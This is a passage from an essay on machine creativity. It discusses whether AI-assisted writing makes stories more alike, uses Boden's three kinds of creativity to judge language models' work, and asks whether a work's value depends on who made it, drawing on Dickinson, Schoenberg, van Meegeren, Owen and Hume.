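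Machines can also make people's work more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated the stories of writers who could request up to five ideas as about 8 per cent more novel than those of unaided writers. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided ones. AI ideas could therefore help each writer while leaving readers with less variety.

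A larger comparison suggests that different models share narrative habits. *StoryScope* (2026) analysed 51,336 stories that five models wrote from the same set of prompts. It described each story by its narrative choices, and on that measure the five models clustered tightly together, well apart from human stories. Most of the separation remained after the stories were edited to remove differences in style.

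However, sameness depends partly on what people ask for. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave a model an invented biography for each author before it wrote. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, the machine's versions of prize-nominated fiction averaged 0.58, compared with 0.64 for human fiction of that kind. By this measure, a machine can produce more varied work than people do. The two findings are compatible, because stories can vary in subject and vocabulary and still build their plots in the same ways.

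Sameness isn't always a fault in one artist. Few readers complain that Dickinson's poems are recognisably hers. Sameness matters more when many books come from the same source. Readers can turn to another poet if one repeats herself, but they may have fewer alternatives if millions of writers use the same few models. The 30 author-trained models in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this, since each wrote in a different voice. But all 30 voices came from living authors, and nobody has shown that the same method could produce a new voice as distinctive as theirs.

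### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden's account of creativity helps to explain what such a voice would require. She divides creativity into three kinds:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in new ways, as a poet does by comparing a lover to a summer's day.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style. Bach did this when he wrote preludes and fugues in every major and minor key.
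- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, so that artists can make things that weren't possible before. Schoenberg did this when he gave up writing music in a home key.

Huang and colleagues judge that current models' work is mostly combinational, with limited exploration and almost no sign of transformation. This may underrate the models' exploration. When trained writers find a model's passage better than a human imitation and closer to the author's style, the model seems to have explored that style successfully. EMI arguably explored Bach's style in 1997. The evidence for transformation is much weaker, because nearly every test asks the machine to write in an existing style.

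Blind tests would also be bad at detecting transformation, because work that breaks the rules often looks like a mistake to people who know them. Dickinson's editors removed many of her dashes and smoothed some of her rhymes before her poems first appeared in 1890. Readers in a blind test that year might well have preferred the edited versions, and a model trained on their preferences would have learned to make the same kinds of changes.

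Hume's test of time would be better, but it is slow, and no poem by a language model is yet ten years old. As in science, an earlier sign would be people taking up an idea that a machine had introduced, as composers took up Schoenberg's. A musical version of Hassabis's general relativity test would train a model only on music written before 1900 and see whether it ever leaves the home key for a reason that a musician would find interesting. The reason matters because any random string of notes also leaves the key.

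### Whether the maker matters

Outside blind tests, people usually know who made a work, and this affects how they judge art, just as it affects how they judge moral advice. In a 2023 experiment, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled some as human-made. People rated those pictures as more beautiful, profound and valuable than the others. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes how trained writers reacted when they learned that AI had written a passage they preferred. Some questioned their own standards of good writing, while others began to contrast how humans and machines write.

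This is sometimes prejudice, but some people think that a work's value really does depend on its maker. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius declared a newly found painting a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The picture looked the same, but people could no longer consider it a great achievement of the 17th century, and most would say they had learned something relevant about it.

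The argument is stronger when a work depends on what its maker lived through. Wilfred Owen wrote "Dulce et Decorum Est", a poem about a man dying in a gas attack, after fighting in the First World War. Part of its force is that he had been there, and the same words from a machine would not be testimony. Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that models have no intentions, don't consciously judge their own work and have no bodily experience to draw on. They add that they are not disputing the quality of the output.

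Hume gives the usual reply, that a critic should consider only the work itself and set aside friendship or hostility towards its maker. People admire Homer although they know almost nothing about his life, not even whether he was one person. Writers don't always need to have experienced what they describe. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, and many readers who had fought found it convincing. Hume does allow critics to consider a work's purpose and intended audience, but a machine's poem can have both, if only because someone asked for it.

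Each side seems to be right about a different thing. A poem is a piece of language, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it can also be something a person did. Counting only human acts as art excludes machines by definition, however well they write. But a reader who wants to know what war was like from someone who fought in it has a good reason to choose Owen over a machine, or over Crane, who hadn't fought either.
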